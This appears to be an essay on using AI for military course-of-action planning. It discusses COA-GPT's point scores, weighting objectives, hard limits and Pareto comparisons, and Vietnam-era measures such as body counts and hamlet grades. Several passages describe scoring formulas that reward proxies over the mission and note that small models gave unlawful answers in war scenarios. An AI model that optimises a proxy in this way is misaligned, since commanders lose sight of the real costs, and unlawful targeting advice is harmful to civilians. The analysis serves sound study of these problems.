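Sometimes the important question isn't in the documents. James Moorhouse, an Australian wargame designer, writes in Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) that the question a sponsor asks at the first meeting usually isn't the one that matters. He tends to learn the real question later, over coffee or by noticing who else comes to the meeting. Moorhouse finds AI useful for running structured exercises that redefine an issue and check assumptions, but the sponsor has to trust the person across the table enough to say what the worry is. He adds that a model left alone tends to include everything, so a person must decide what to leave out and explain to the sponsor why a favourite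 issue is missing.

This is one designer's experience, but it fits a headquarters well. A general may know that he would rather delay the war plan than embarrass a particular minister, but not want to say so in a document that forty people will read. A planner who hears it in the corridor can ask a much better question. It is hard to predict whether generals will confide in software instead, though some people might find it easier to admit a doubt to a machine than to a colonel.

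### Whether a better prompt would have helped

Denzel writes that the broken framings were "not a failure of prompting or data". He makes the same argument about AI-optimised plans in general, saying that no refinement can reveal a priority in the data because an authority has to assert it.

He is right about the priority. In the invented headquarters, exact staffing figures proved that the negotiation and the war plan were in conflict, but not which should wait. Better data could show what each delay would cost. Two commanders could still read the same figures and choose differently, without either making a factual mistake. (A program that scores plans by number needs the same choice in the form of weights.)

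Denzel's claim about prompting is harder to accept. The planners finally recommended keeping three roles separate, which is a framing they could have asked a model for. If they first asked for one construct that covered everything, the wording of their prompts caused some of the distortion. Denzel doesn't publish the prompts, so readers can't tell. His remedy, generating several framings and comparing them, is also a better way of prompting. Once a commander has chosen a priority, a planner can write it into the prompt.

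*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of mission analysis developed mainly at Scale AI, provides some evidence on what models do with written guidance. It tested twenty models on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. Another model graded the results against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. In one scenario, American forces must protect Cuban civilians now, while the staff has orders only to plan for a possible change of regime. One requirement is that the brief point out the tension between these two tasks and keep them separate.

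The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a judgement that no document contained. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. Models did well on limits that higher headquarters had imposed and badly on the decisions the situation would force on the commander.

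These results support both sides. They back Denzel's warning that a polished brief can leave out what a commander needs to decide, and the test included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are much newer than the models his team had. But the gap between 58 and 33 per cent suggests that writing a judgement into the guidance makes a model more likely to use it, although the inferred items may be harder in other ways. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues included no briefs written by people, so nobody knows whether a tired human staff would beat 62 per cent.

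The models in that test wrote each brief in response to a single prompt. The view opposed to Denzel's is that a capable model should ask questions first. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a paper on training assistants to ask, argues that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, so a request can be ill-posed even when the assistant could carry out every possible reading of it. The paper therefore treats asking the user as the way to establish which reading is meant. In the Japan case, a model might have replied that the documents describe at least three jobs, that two of them compete for the same staff, and that it needed to know which of those two should take priority in a crisis.

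Models can already do some of this. In the *AM-Bench* tests, agents' task completion rate was 57 percentage points lower when the goal was missing or vague than when they had full instructions, partly because some of them stopped to ask for what they needed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete software tasks to study which missing information affects success most and which questions users can answer, so that models can learn to ask accordingly. Asking well is still difficult. In the trials for *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31 per cent. If a model asks a general many needless questions, the general will probably stop reading before reaching the important one.

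Software tasks also differ from the case in Japan. In the *LHAW* trials, the simulated user had the full original instructions and only had to supply the missing part. A commander may not have decided which role comes first. If so, he has no answer to give the model, but its question can still make him notice that he needs one. Denzel would presumably welcome that, because he wants AI to help locate the decisions that belong to the commander. The remaining disagreement is whether the model can find those decisions or whether planners have to find them by noticing where its framings fail.

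An experiment could test this. Experienced planners would study a command's documents and list the conflicts between its roles before seeing any AI output. Three groups of models would then get the same documents. The first would be asked for a single mission statement, and the second for a list of conflicts and missing priorities. The third would have the same task as the second but could also question the commander. If the second and third groups found most of the conflicts on the planners' list, the trouble in Japan was at least partly due to prompting. If they still smoothed over the conflicts, Denzel's stronger claim would look right, at least for those models. The organisers should also include a group of planners working without AI, since his account can't show what the models added.

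The experimenters could test his claim about priorities separately by asking the models' best questions to several commanders who had read the same documents. If the commanders ranked the roles differently, and kept their rankings after hearing each other's reasons, the documents did not contain the priority. If they all gave the same ranking, the documents probably did contain it, and the models might have found it with a better prompt.

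## Turning a commander's intent into an objective a program can score

After a commander decides which aim comes first, someone must still express that decision in numbers before a program can use it to rank plans. COA-GPT, which two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2024, is a well-documented attempt to build such a program. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but its scoring method still matters because newer systems also rank plans by formula.

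### How COA-GPT produced a plan

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used a long prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and for a version of GPT-4 that could also read images, instead of training a new model. The prompt gave the model the role of a commander's assistant and included short excerpts from doctrine, such as the forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks. The commander then supplied the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and position.

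In the test scenario, Operation TigerClaw, an armoured task force had to cross a river from west to east, destroy all enemy forces and finally seize an objective called Lion East. The terrain description gave the coordinates of four bridges. The friendly side had 16 units, nine of them armoured, and the enemy had 17, mostly mechanised infantry.

The model returned each plan in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. A plan had a name, a paragraph on strategy and one command for every friendly unit. Each command either sent the unit to a point on the map, fighting whatever it met on the way, or sent it to attack a particular enemy unit. The model also had to explain in the strategy paragraph why the plan was acceptable, meaning that it balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained.

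This format limited what a commander could express. The prompt contained doctrine on defence and withdrawal, but both commands were for attacking. Each unit also followed its first command throughout the simulation. A commander had no direct way, for example, to order two tank units to hold back until the enemy had committed its own reserve.

A person could look at the plan as arrows on a map and ask for changes in ordinary language. To keep the tests comparable, Goecks and Waytowich gave the same two corrections every time. The first told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second told only the scout to go to one bridge and told the other ground units to move in two groups towards the enemy's artillery. Goecks and Waytowich report that the model followed both.

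A modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, then simulated the approved plan. The game's own software controlled the enemy. Enemy ground units defended fixed positions near the crossings, and an aviation unit flew a set patrol. The game awarded points as follows.

| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| A friendly unit advances over a bridge | +10 |
| An enemy unit is out of action | +10 |
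| A friendly unit retreats over a bridge it had crossed | −10 |
| A friendly unit is lost | −10 |

The penalty for retreating stops a unit from earning points repeatedly by driving back and forth. But none of these terms rewards seizing Lion East, the mission's final aim. If all 16 units cross once and put all 17 enemy units out of action without loss, they score 330, whether or not any of them reaches Lion East.

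The points also determine how losses are weighed against gains. A unit that crosses a bridge and is then lost adds nothing to the score, the same as a unit that never moved. If it also defeats one enemy unit, the score rises by 10. Losing a tank unit lowers the score by as much as losing the scout. An attack in which all 16 units cross, defeat all 17 enemy units and lose ten of their own scores 230. So does an attack in which 14 cross, defeat ten and lose one. A commander who had to fight again the next week would see a large difference between these results.

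### Where the points came from

Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with programs trained on the scenario by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The best of these programs had started from one human demonstration and then trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT needed no such training and wrote a plan in seconds. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times.

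On average, COA-GPT with text alone outscored all the earlier programs before anyone corrected its plans. The version that also used an image roughly matched them at first and outscored them after correction. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below the human expert's average. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or any of the other programs, even after both corrections.

The total score makes this hard to notice. COA-GPT inflicted about the same enemy losses as the other programs and suffered more of its own, so its higher score probably came from the bridge terms. The expert also had fewer friendly losses and more enemy losses than COA-GPT and all the other programs, yet scored only slightly higher than COA-GPT, so COA-GPT must have made up most of the difference at the bridges. Crossing the river was part of the mission, so awarding points for it was not a mistake.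 But a commander who saw only the totals would not know that COA-GPT's plans had traded units for crossings.

Some of COA-GPT's extra losses may not be due to the quality of its plans. It gave one set of orders at the start, while the expert directed units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle and the learned programs also gave continuous commands. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this difference as the reason for the losses, which is plausible, but they did not test it by letting COA-GPT revise its orders during the fight.

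They also conclude that the plans were aligned with the commander's intent. Their evidence is that the model carried out two specific corrections and the scores rose. But the person who gave those corrections had already done much of the tactical thinking by working out that the artillery and the enemy aircraft mattered most. A better test would give the model only a statement of purpose and ask the commander who wrote it to judge the plans.

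Gallitelli objects that COA-GPT's score weights losses on both sides equally and omits the enemy's will, civilians and long-term consequences. He also warns that counting enemy losses could favour a bloody frontal attack over a manoeuvre around the enemy. But the written mission in TigerClaw was to destroy all hostile forces, so a score that rewards destruction matches it. A commander who was willing to bypass the defenders should have changed the order first.

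### Newer systems and their formulas

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) proposes a South Korean design for automating the whole planning process. A language model would extract the tasks and end state from a higher headquarters' order, and other models would estimate the enemy's positions from doctrine, terrain and sensor reports. The system would then generate many plans, simulate each against the enemy's most likely plan, and compare them by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. It would have to explain its comparison, and the commander would keep final authority. The paper reports no experiments.

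Park and colleagues describe the final choice of plan in two ways. In one passage, the program weighs all the criteria together. In another, it selects the plan with the highest likelihood of success and examines that plan's weaknesses afterwards. Under the second rule, the program would choose a plan with an 81 per cent chance of success that loses half the force over one with an 80 per cent chance that loses a tenth of it. They also include hospitals and cultural sites in the analysis of the battlefield, but do not name harm to them among the criteria for comparing plans.

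*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built and tested at Zhengzhou University in China, that plans simulated air raids on a defended command centre. Separate AI agents look for routes, estimate the results and write a timed plan, and a rule-based program sends the plan back if it breaks limits on resources or timing. Another model then plays the defender, predicting where the bombers will go and moving its defences in response. This defender is a clear advance on the enemy in COA-GPT, which mostly waited at the bridges.

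The system ranks plans with this formula:

Plan score = a × success rate − b × cost − c × deviation from the planned routes

Cost combines aircraft lost and ammunition used, which adds two more weights, so someone has to choose five numbers. In one test, the full system succeeded in 86 per cent of runs and lost 1.33 aircraft on average, against 72 per cent and 2.28 when a single model wrote the plan in one step. The full system took about a second longer to destroy the target, in a simulation that lasted at most 20 seconds. Huang and colleagues prefer a slower but more reliable plan, which is often right. But a commander trying to hit a missile launcher before it drives away might disagree, and the formula would not reflect that concern because it has no term for time.

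Research on game-playing programs shows how such numbers can arise. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the program that directs a group of simulated aircraft gains 1 point for a kill and loses 1 for an aircraft destroyed, but loses 2 if an aircraft leaves the permitted area. That program's reward omits the penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) sets the standard reward for obeying a command at 12, with penalties of 6 for an explicit failure and 8 for running out of time. When success is out of reach, the program therefore loses less by failing outright than by running out of time. The paper acknowledges that its intermediate rewards may not preserve the best strategy for either winning the game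 or carrying out the command. Such numbers can help a program learn without representing what a commander values.

The written report on a simulation can also be scored. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) used language models to write reports on simulated battles, and had people and other models grade them. Accuracy and practicality each counted for 30 per cent of the score, and completeness and attractive layout for 20 per cent each. If two reports both get 8 out of 10 for completeness and practicality, one with 6 for accuracy and 10 for layout scores 7.8 overall, while one with 9 for accuracy and 5 for layout scores 7.7. The first report ranks higher, although the second would be more useful to a commander.

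### Two plans and one weight

A small invented example shows what can go missing between an intent and a score. A commander writes: "Take the river line quickly, keep the brigade fit to fight again, and leave the enemy unwilling to continue." The simulator can forecast how many days the attack will take and how many vehicles it will cost. A programmer therefore turns "quickly" into days and "fit to fight again" into vehicles lost, and combines them:

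Cost = w × days + vehicles lost

The plan with the lowest cost ranks first. The weight w is the number of vehicles that one day is worth.

| Plan | Days | Vehicles lost | Cost if w = 10 | Cost if w = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 65 | 40 |

Plan A takes three fewer days than plan B but loses 25 more vehicles. If w, the number of vehicles a day is worth, is 10, plan A wins by 5 points. If w is 5, plan B wins by 10, even though the forecasts are the same. Plan A wins whenever w is above about 8.3.

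Quite possibly nobody in the headquarters has ever said what a day is worth. The programmer may have chosen 10 because it is a round number, or kept a setting from an exercise in which time was short. If the briefing shows only "60 against 65", the commander can approve plan A without realising that it would lose 25 more vehicles to finish three days sooner. He might well agree if an ally is about to run out of ammunition, or refuse if the brigade has to attack again next week.

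The formula also gives every vehicle the same value. In a brigade with 50 tanks, losing the first five does harm, but losing the last five may leave the infantry with no armoured support. A more elaborate formula could increase the penalty for each vehicle as losses mount, but somebody would have to decide how quickly it should rise.

The objective omits the third part of the intent, which was to leave the enemy unwilling to continue. The simulation stops when the river line falls, so the programmer had nothing to count. Suppose plan A's fast, heavy attack scatters the defenders into the villages, where they keep fighting for another three weeks, while plan B leads most of them to surrender. The program would still give plan A a cost of 60 and plan B a cost of 65, however long the resistance lasted.

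Adding a term for resistance would require a forecast and another weight, but once someone notices that the term is missing, the staff can make some progress without either. At w = 10, plan A leads by only 5 points, so the commander can ask whether longer resistance would be worse than losing five more vehicles. If officers agree that three weeks of fighting in the villages obviously would be, plan B should rank first, even without a precise forecast.

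People leave things out too. A staff that compares plans by discussion may value a day differently in the morning than in the evening, and a forceful colonel may decide the result. A written formula at least lets other officers find the weight and object to it, provided the headquarters shows them the formula and they have time to read it.

### The evil genie

*The Evil Genie*, by US Air Force major Joseph Hoecherl, looks more broadly at military organisations that automate their decisions. It opens with a joke in which a man wishes to be rich and the genie starts calling him Rich. AI does not set out to cheat anyone, Hoecherl says, but it will try to deliver what people ask for, whether or not it is what they want. With present systems, he therefore worries less about a machine with its own aims than about one that solves exactly the problem it was given.

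His main example is an Air Force measure of readiness, the number of available people divided by the number of authorised posts. A unit with 90 people for 100 posts scores 90 per cent. If the Air Force abolishes ten posts, the score rises to 100 per cent, although the unit has gained no people. If it instead increases both posts and people by 10 per cent, the unit has 99 people for 110 posts and still scores 90 per cent. The ratio therefore can't show how many posts a unit needs. Hoecherl recalls that a group tasked with improving readiness at certain units was advised to block any growth in those units' posts so that the figures could recover.

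In that case a person made the recommendation, and other people could reject it. Hoecherl argues that automation leaves fewer people to check whether a measure is adequate. He adds that an organisation tends to promote officers who do well on its existing measures, and that these officers are the least likely to challenge those measures once they are senior. Subordinates who learn to manipulate the numbers make the problem worse. The smaller headquarters in the October proposal would need officers who challenge the machine, and promoting officers this way could leave it with too few.

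Under a test Hoecherl proposes, measures need more work if someone can imagine a good real outcome with bad numbers, or a bad outcome with good numbers. Both are possible with COA-GPT's points. The task force could score highly by defeating every enemy unit without ever going to Lion East. Or the enemy could withdraw when the scout crosses the first bridge, so that the scout takes Lion East alone and earns only 10 points.

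Someone with enough imagination can make almost any measure fail this test, though, so it is more useful for finding missing terms than as a standard that a formula must pass. Hoecherl also overstates his case when he writes that a metric which matches good outcomes 80 per cent of the time will bring disaster the other 20 per cent, since many mismatches do little harm. But a program that searches thousands of plans for the highest score can make mismatches more common than a sample of ordinary plans would suggest, because it picks out both good plans and plans that score highly only because the formula leaves out something bad about them.

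### Hard limits

One remedy is to treat a value as a limit instead of trading it off against others. If the commander will not accept the loss of more than 30 vehicles, the program rejects plan A no matter how much a day is worth. The rule-based checker in the Zhengzhou system enforces limits on resources and timing this way, and returns each violation to the planner for repair. Limits suit cases in which no gain would justify the harm, such as a deliberate attack on a hospital.

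Limits are cruder for losses. A limit of 30 vehicles accepts a plan with a forecast loss of 29 and rejects one with 31, though no simulator is accurate enough to tell them apart. A limit on the average also allows plans that sometimes lose far more, so the commander might instead require that the chance of losing more than 30 vehicles stay below one in ten. Below the limit, the program still trades vehicles for time at the same rate as before, and it may treat losses of up to 30 as acceptable if they save time.

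The software must also be able to enforce the limits it is given. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, including military targets beside protected buildings and fighters who used civilians as shields. The leading closed models generally gave lawful answers, but small models designed for limited hardware gave illegal ones in up to almost 70 per cent of cases. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the figure does not estimate how often such models would recommend something illegal in routine use. Still, Adler would give brigades and battalions compressed models of roughly this kind. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced the violations.

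A separate program can block any strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital more dependably than an instruction in a prompt can, but it won't protect a clinic missing from the list. It also can't as easily judge proportionality, which under the law of war depends on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

### Objectives side by side

Another remedy is to report unlike quantities separately instead of adding them together. The program could show the commander that plan A takes 2 days and loses 40 vehicles, that plan B takes 5 days and loses 15, and that nobody has estimated the resistance afterwards. An empty column for resistance would show the commander what the comparison leaves out. Hoecherl similarly recommends that software offer a varied set of good options if its designers can't quantify everything that matters.

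The program can still discard some plans without weighting the objectives. A plan that takes 6 days and loses 20 vehicles is worse than plan B on both counts. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), a paper on driving trucks, gives the general rule that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier, along which improving one objective makes another worse.

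Showing the whole frontier can reveal plans that a weighted sum would never recommend. Suppose plan C takes 4 days and loses 25 vehicles. Neither A nor B dominates it, and it would suit a commander who must reach the river by the fourth day and can't accept losing 40 vehicles. But trying more weights would never make the program recommend plan C, because plan B has a lower weighted sum when w is below about 8.3, and plan A does when w is above that.

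A table gets harder to use as objectives are added. The program can discard many plans when there are two objectives, but with eight, nearly every plan is best at something. The commander may then face 60 options and ask an aide for the best three, which the aide has to choose using weights that nobody has written down.

### Changing the weights

The easiest remedy is to rerun the comparison with different weights and report where the order changes. In the example, the staff would tell the commander that plan A ranks first if a day is worth more than about 8.3 vehicles, and plan B if it is worth less. Most commanders would find it easier to say whether three days are worth 25 vehicles than to supply a value for w. If the commander thinks a day is worth between one and three vehicles, plan B ranks first whatever the exact figure. If the commander's range is five to ten, which includes 8.3,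 the program should show that the plans can't be ranked.

The forecasts need the same treatment. If plan A would lose 36 vehicles instead of 40, a small difference when predicting a battle, the crossover falls from 8.3 to 7. A commander who values a day at eight vehicles should then choose plan A instead of plan B.

The assumed enemy can matter even more. Huang and colleagues ran seven plans against several simulated opponents. One plan had the highest success rate, 84 per cent, against the opponent without a predictive model. Against the opponent trained to concentrate on the most valuable aircraft, its success rate fell to 53 per cent, tied for last place. Staff who tested every possible weight against only the first opponent would not have seen this drop.

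Varying the weights also can't reveal a term that nobody included. Plan A scores better than plan B at every w above 8.3, and a chart of these results would look thorough even though no run included the three weeks of fighting in the villages. Before looking at any scores, an officer could list each phrase of the commander's intent and write the term that represents it alongside. The phrase "leave the enemy unwilling to continue" would have no term, and the commander could decide what to do about that before either plan was ruled out.

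## Vietnam: counting bodies, grading hamlets and reading enemy morale

In Vietnam, the United States judged a whole war by a few measures. The Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, held no front line to follow on a map, and a village might obey the government by day and the guerrillas by night. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had used statistics to help revive the Ford Motor Company, and he wanted similar figures for the war. *Are We Winning?*, a history of how US forces assess their operations, describes the result as the first systematic attempt to measure progress in a counterinsurgency, a war against guerrillas who live among the population (Mushen and Schroden, 2014).

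Soldiers counted enemy dead to find out whether enemy forces were shrinking. Advisers graded villages to judge whether the government was gaining control, and researchers questioned prisoners to learn whether the guerrillas still wanted to fight.

### The crossover point

In 1966 the United States adopted a strategy of attrition, which meant killing communist fighters faster than the Viet Cong and North Vietnam could replace them. Planners called the moment when losses overtook replacements the crossover point. The theory behind it is a subtraction:

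Change in enemy strength = new recruits + soldiers arriving from the North − losses

The enemy force shrinks for as long as the result is negative. The body count supplied most of the last term. Units across the country reported how many enemy fighters they had killed, and analysts at the US headquarters in Saigon processed the reports with computers. According to Mushen and Schroden, the body count was the main measure of progress from 1966 to 1968.

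A moderate error in the body count can reverse the estimate of whether enemy forces are growing or shrinking. Suppose the enemy gains 8,000 fighters a month and loses 6,000, but units report 9,000 dead. Headquarters calculates that enemy forces will shrink by 12,000 in a year, but they grow by 24,000.

Body counts were inaccurate for several reasons. Soldiers often couldn't confirm how many people they had killed, and some officers raised their figures because their superiors wanted to see progress towards the crossover point. Units also disagreed about whom to count, and some included civilians. In free-fire zones, where soldiers had general permission to shoot, US forces assumed that everyone they killed was an enemy, according to Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*. One way to check a count is to compare it with the number of captured weapons. In Operation Speedy Express,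 in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the Army claimed nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured fewer than 800 weapons. Guerrillas sometimes carried off the weapons of their dead, and porters were unarmed, but so large a gap is hard to explain unless many of the dead were civilians.

The national total may still have been about right, because many communist soldiers died where no American could count them. If so, the errors cancelled out by chance, which would not help anyone using the figures to compare one battalion or province with another.

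Headquarters also needed to know how many fighters the enemy had to begin with. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) examines this estimate, called the enemy order of battle, as one of the reporting systems the United States built to track the war. US estimates of communist strength were usually well below the true figure. If headquarters believes it faces 200,000 fighters when there are 300,000, a loss of 60,000 looks like 30 per cent of the enemy's force instead of 20.

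Mushen and Schroden think inaccuracy was the lesser problem with the body count. They argue that even a perfect count would have been a poor measure of progress against guerrillas, because the strategy behind it was wrong. The Viet Cong could often choose whether to fight, so they could reduce their casualties by hiding for a few months. Even when their casualties were heavy, they could still tax, recruit and govern in the villages.

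The count also affected what officers did. For example, a battalion commander with a company to spare for a week might have to choose between guarding a village and searching the hills. If the company guards the village, the guerrillas will probably stay away and the week's report will show no enemy dead. If it searches the hills, the report might show fifteen. Guarding the village may do more to win the war, but a commander who has only a few months in the post and wants a good evaluation has a reason to choose the hills.

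An article in War on the Rocks, drawing on the historian Gregory Daddis, partly defends the headquarters on this point. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam until 1968, knew the limits of the body count and used many other measures. According to the article, most of the damage happened in the field, where units relied too heavily on the count and it gave them bad incentives. A general can therefore do harm by asking for a number every month, even if he treats it with caution himself.

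### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System was meant to track what officials called pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control and improve life there. It began in January 1967 at the defence secretary's request. Every month, the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets, the small settlements that make up a Vietnamese village.

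*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes a worksheet with 35 topics, including guerrilla attacks, Viet Cong taxes, clinics, schools and drinking water. The adviser gave grades from A to E under six factors. Three covered security (the enemy's military activity, its political activity and the hamlet's own defences), and three covered development (local government, health and education, and the economy). Hamlets under Viet Cong control went into a separate category. The grades could then be averaged for the hamlet, with A worth 5 points and E worth 1.

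Two very different hamlets can have the same average. A hamlet with a good school, but where guerrillas move about at night, might get a D (2 points) on every security factor and an A (5 points) on every development factor, for an average of 3.5. A poorer but safer hamlet with B (4 points) for security and C (3 points) for development would also average 3.5. Mushen and Schroden criticise the system for losing detail in this way. Analysts in Saigon had 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets to report on each month, and they reduced the results to one overall pacification number for the Pentagon's leaders, which left out local detail.

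Advisers had little time to collect that detail. The study sampled 40 districts, about 18 per cent of those with advisers, which implies about 220 such districts and more than 50 hamlets for each adviser. To see every hamlet every month, an adviser would have had to visit nearly two a day, some of them dangerous, on top of his other work.

The system was also an early database. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes it as a combination of population records and monthly surveys that was already highly controversial at the time. ctrlall's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, a set of notes on the surviving manuals, lists programs that checked incoming data, updated the files and calculated a "Bayesian score". Documentation from the US National Archives (NARA) includes decision tables for the 1970 version, in which advisers answered more factual questions and a computer worked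 out the grade.

Bayesian scoring revises the odds of each grade as answers arrive. Suppose a hamlet is equally likely to deserve a B or a D, and the adviser reports that Viet Cong tax collectors came last month. If such visits are four times as common in D hamlets, the odds become four to one in favour of D. If the adviser also reports that the school is open, and open schools are twice as common in B hamlets, the odds fall to two to one. This method is more consistent than an adviser's general impression, but someone still has to estimate these ratios, and the calculation assumes that the two answers are independent. That assumption could fail if, for example, the Viet Cong left a school open because its teacher worked for them.

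### A check in 106 hamlets

In 1967 the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, an American research company, to find out whether the grades could be trusted. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool directed the work. Fieldwork began in August, five months before communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. American teams questioned advisers in 40 districts and promised them anonymity. Separately, students from Saigon University interviewed 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets, without knowing what grades the advisers had given.

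Pool and colleagues turned the answers into their own grades and measured how closely these correlated with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of grades rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relation.

| Grades compared with the adviser's | All factors | Security | Development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From villagers' interviews | 0.07 | Too little information | Too little information |
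| From hamlet chiefs' interviews | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| From the study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The study concludes that the system was basically sound for tracking the country and its districts, and reasonably reliable on security. It reports less confidence in the system's reliability on development, and warns against using some individual grades to judge a single hamlet.

These conclusions claim somewhat more than the correlations support. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of grades that the other can account for, and that share is only 28 per cent even on security, and less than 1 per cent for villagers. Pool and colleagues reply that the interviews were unreliable too, so the advisers' grades probably matched the real situation better than they matched anyone's answers. This is a fair point, because villagers could speak to only 16 of the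 35 topics, and a farmer who tells a stranger that the guerrillas came last night takes a risk.

Other features of the check could have made agreement look better than it was. A hamlet chief and an American adviser may both have heard the same story from the same district official, which would make their agreement weak evidence about the hamlet. The analysts' grades were not independent either, because they had to fall between those of the villagers and the chiefs. And the students could not safely enter any hamlet graded E or under Viet Cong control, so they could not check the grades where the government was weakest.

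Pool and colleagues say they tested whether different observers agreed (reliability), not whether the grades were true (validity). Small Wars Journal later published the claim that independent studies had found the system both valid and reliable, but the 1968 study can't show that it was valid.

The study checked for cheating and found none. Advisers' grades did not drift upwards over their tours, and advisers were no more optimistic about security than other observers. They were more optimistic about development, which may have been an honest mistake by officers who knew how much the government had spent on wells and schools but not whether villagers appreciated them. To reduce the risk of inflated grades, the study still recommended judging advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress, and letting them change grades without justifying the changes to their superiors. It also proposed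 an asterisk for any grade that changed because the adviser had learned more about the hamlet, so that analysts would not mistake the change for an improvement in security.

### Interviews with prisoners and defectors

In 1964, RAND, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, began to study why the Viet Cong kept fighting. Its Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Project relied on long interviews rather than grades. RAND's *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* draws on interviews with 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects, conducted by a team of Americans and Vietnamese between July and December of that year. The team, led by Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, described a committed and disciplined enemy whose soldiers believed they were fighting for independence and a fairer society, which was unwelcome news for anyone who hoped bombing would break the movement.

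Leon Gouré took over the work in Saigon soon afterwards and was much more hopeful, reporting that air strikes and artillery were wearing down the guerrillas' morale. The Online Archive of California lists a February 1966 report by Gouré and two colleagues on the interviews from the second half of 1965. Gouré also briefed generals and visiting officials, and his findings reached McNamara. The findings gave people who already favoured heavier bombing an argument that bombing was working.

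Konrad Kellen, whom RAND brought in later, disagreed. He read the interviews and concluded that the enemy was nowhere near giving up. In an interview that Gladwell plays in the history podcast episode *Saigon, 1965*, Kellen recalls finding Gouré "extremely partisan" for South Vietnam, though he adds that this was part of Gouré's job. In 1969, Kellen and other RAND analysts publicly called for the United States to withdraw.

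Part of the change from 1964 to 1965 could have been real. American combat troops and far more aircraft arrived between the two sets of interviews, and some fighters may well have been more frightened. But Kellen's disagreement suggests that the transcripts were open to a lot of interpretation. RAND could have tested this by removing the dates from both sets of interviews and asking several analysts to grade each fighter's commitment. If they had graded the later fighters lower, Gouré would have had a stronger case.

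Even a fair reader would have had an unrepresentative sample. Suppose ten of a unit's 200 fighters defect, and eight of them say the bombing broke their will. An analyst who interviews all ten will find that 80 per cent had lost heart, but those eight are only 4 per cent of the unit, and nobody has questioned the 190 who stayed. Prisoners are a better sample in this respect because they did not all choose to leave, although they have good reasons to tell their captors what they hope to hear. Adding more defectors does not solve the problem. Carrier and Thomson (1966), in *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale*, had personnel cards for more than a thousand, enough to describe defectors but of little help in judging the morale of everyone else.

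Even perfect knowledge of enemy morale would not have settled what to do. Miserable fighters can stay because their officers watch them or because their families live in the next village. Anyone using later methods of estimating morale has to deal with the same gap between what people feel and what they do.

### Measures that become targets

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody uses it to control people. *Goodhart's Law*, an essay by the Australia-based researcher Zac Rogers in Grounded Curiosity, credits the more familiar wording about measures and targets to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Before 1966, a unit that reported many enemy dead had probably won a fight. Once promotion depended partly on these reports, a high figure might also mean that the unit had counted farmers among the enemy dead.

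CNA's *Goodhart's Law* (2022), a report by a research organisation that advises the US Navy, explains why armed forces keep having this problem. It distinguishes measures of performance, which record whether somebody did a task, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether the task brought the desired result. In a hamlet, the number of wells dug is a measure of performance. Whether families feel safe enough at home to stop moving into town at dusk is closer to a measure of effectiveness. The number of wells is easier to count and to manipulate, so staffs tend to settle for counting wells, bodies or targets struck.

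CNA classes the body count as a measure of performance. Officers who believed in attrition would have considered it a measure of effectiveness, because a shrinking enemy was the result they wanted. The same number can be either kind of measure, depending on the strategy, so sorting measures into these two groups won't help a staff whose strategy is mistaken.

Goodhart's law also explains less of the story than people sometimes claim. It fits the inflated body counts well, but it fits the hamlet grades less well, since Pool and colleagues found no sign of inflation in them. It has little to do with Gouré, who had no monthly figure to raise.

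### The Blanken-Lepore model

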